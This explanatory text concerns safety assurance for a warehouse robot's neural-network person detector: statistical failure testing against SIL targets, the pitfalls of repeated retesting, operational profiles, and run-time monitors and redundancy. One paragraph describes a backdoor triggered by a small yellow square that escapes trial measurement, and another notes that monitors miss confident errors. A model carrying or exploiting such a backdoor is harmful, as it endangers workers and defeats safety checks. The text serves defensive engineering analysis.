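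Their reply is that safety engineering doesn't promise the complete absence of harm anyway. Engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard, and a developer can try to show that the network's errors keep the system below it. Kaindl and Kramer suggest doing this with a generalisation bound, a theorem of the form

$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + f$$

where $f$ depends on the type of model, the data and the required confidence. When they wrote, such bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude too large. A developer can avoid $f$ by counting failures in fresh trials that played no part in training.

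The robot's top claim could then read: *in warehouses that meet the stated description, the stop function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, with 95 percent confidence.* Unlike the first version, this claim can be true even if the network still gets billions of images wrong, as long as the robot rarely encounters them.

Ladkin calls statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial, and IEC 61508-3 doesn't require developers to quantify software failures. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends statistical testing where practicable, but treats claims below $10^{-4}$ failures per demand, or $10^{-4}$ dangerous failures per year, with extreme caution. The robot's target of one failure in a million hours is less ambitious, at about 0.009 failures a year, almost 90 times the regulators' figure. But the robot has to interpret photographs,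 while a reactor's protection system usually carries out a simple shutdown calculation on a few measurements.

A developer can also misuse the method by retraining and retesting after each failure. Kaindl and Kramer propose adding data and retraining until the bound is good enough. Suppose the team retrains the network 20 times and every version fails exactly as often as the limit allows. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing a test at 95 percent confidence by luck. The chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent, even if the team collects fresh trials each time. The team has to give the final version a stricter test or report all 20 attempts.

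### Failure-free trials for SIL 1 and SIL 2

If the robot meets ten people an hour and the stop function fails in each encounter with probability $p$, it fails $10p$ times an hour on average. SIL 2 requires fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures an hour, so $p$ must be below $10^{-7}$. For SIL 1, both limits are ten times higher.

As with a clean sample of labels, 95 percent confidence requires about $\ln 20/p$, or $3/p$, trials without a failure.

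The next table compares the robot with a function that is needed at most once a year. For such a function, the standard limits the probability of failure on each demand.

| Level | Limit for rare demands | Trials without a failure | Robot's limit per encounter | Encounters without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

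The same SIL requires 100,000 times as many trials for the robot because the robot has to act about 88,000 times a year and could fail each time. At ten encounters an hour, 30 million encounters take 3 million hours, as in the earlier proven-in-use calculation. If one encounter ended in a failure, the requirement would rise to about 47 million encounters, provided the engineers did not change the network.

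Higher confidence also requires more trials. The regulators cite about 50,000 tests for a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ at 99 percent confidence. The formula gives $\ln 100/10^{-4}$, or about 46,000.

Limits this low exclude most errors that affect a whole group of people. About 1 percent of the people in the robot's images use a wheelchair. If the stop function failed for all of them and nobody else, its failure rate would be right at the SIL 2 limit for rare demands but 100,000 times the robot's own limit. It would fail about 300,000 times in 30 million encounters if the warehouses in the trial had the same share of wheelchair users.

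The calculation also shows that the network alone is far from meeting the target. If the network misses one person in a thousand, a robot that meets ten people an hour misses one every 100 hours, a rate 10,000 times the SIL 2 limit.

### When trials stop being representative

According to the regulators, such calculations assume that the tests reflect real operating conditions and are independent of one another, and that the testers detect every failure. For the robot, the last assumption requires a second source of information about who was in front of it, because the network's output doesn't include the people it missed.

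Independence is hard to achieve because robots meet the same workers repeatedly. Suppose one worker in a thousand wears something, perhaps an unusual coat, that makes the network miss them every time. If the trial takes place in warehouses with 500 workers, the chance that none of them wears it is $0.999^{500}$, or 61 percent. The company could then record 30 million encounters without a failure, although the network would miss one worker in a thousand elsewhere. The company could improve its chance of finding the fault by adding warehouses, but not by running the trial longer in the same ones.

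Even a good trial describes only the conditions in which it took place. Dong and colleagues make this explicit with an *operational profile*, a description of how often a product meets each kind of input. In simplified form,

$$p = \pi_1q_1 + \pi_2q_2 + \dots + \pi_kq_k$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of encounters in situation $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability of a failure in that situation. In the earlier example, half-hidden people made up 1 percent of encounters and the network missed one in ten of them, or one person in a thousand overall. If the warehouse installs new shelving and the share of half-hidden people rises to 5 percent, it misses one in 200. The network hasn't changed, but the result of the trial no longer applies.

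Seasons, new uniforms, worn lamps and a different camera can have the same effect. Workers may also step closer to the robot once they learn that it usually stops. The company can record light levels, clothing and concealment in service, compare them with the trial, and withdraw the claim when the conditions differ too much. Retraining would probably restart the count.

The technical report suggests including rare but dangerous situations in a test more often than they occur in reality. This gives better estimates of $q_i$ for these situations, but the share of failures in the test is then not the failure rate in service. To find that rate, engineers have to use the real shares $\pi_i$ in the formula.

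An attacker can change the profile at will. If nobody carries a small yellow square during the trial, a backdoor triggered by that square adds nothing to the measured failure rate. After the trial, the attacker can choose how often the square appears. A failure rate measured in ordinary use therefore does not show that the system is safe from deliberate attacks, and the assurance case needs separate evidence about suppliers, data and access.

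### Monitors and redundancy

If the team can't exclude enough faults, it can design the robot to tolerate some of them. A run-time monitor checks the network during operation and triggers a safe action when something looks wrong. For the robot, the safe action is to stop. The monitor might react to images unlike those in the training data, or to an output that jumps back and forth. The monitor can still miss failures, because a network may give a wrong answer with high confidence for an image that looks ordinary.

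*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a monitor that detects the dangerous situation directly, without relying on the network. Developers must first look for causes that could disable both the monitor and the network, such as a shared power supply. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, they can treat the network as unrelated to safety, and they build the monitor to the safety integrity level (SIL) that the network would have needed.

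Morikawa and Matsubara also consider three or more networks with different designs, training data and development teams. They caution that each network may still need the measures required for the original SIL. The nuclear regulators go further and reject claims of high reliability based on several unreliable systems. Four systems that each fail once in ten demands can't be treated as one system that fails once in ten thousand, because they may fail on the same demand. The regulators add that fault tolerance works best when faults are already rare and engineers know how they arise, which is seldom true of a trained network.

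A laser scanner beside the camera backs up the robot's network better than a second network would, because it doesn't depend on the brightness of clothing. If the network misses one person every 100 hours, the scanner can miss no more than one in 10,000 of those people. Showing this takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The company would need 3 million hours of ordinary service to collect that many misses by the network, so the scanner saves no testing time there. In a test hall, engineers can stage the situations that the network handles badly and test the scanner in them, but the result is valid only for the situations they know about.

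The company could instead buy a scanner that meets SIL 2 by itself and have it stop the robot for anything within three metres. It would then no longer be dangerous for the network to miss a person. But the robot would also stop for every pallet within that distance, and the company's engineers chose a network because it could tell people from pallets.
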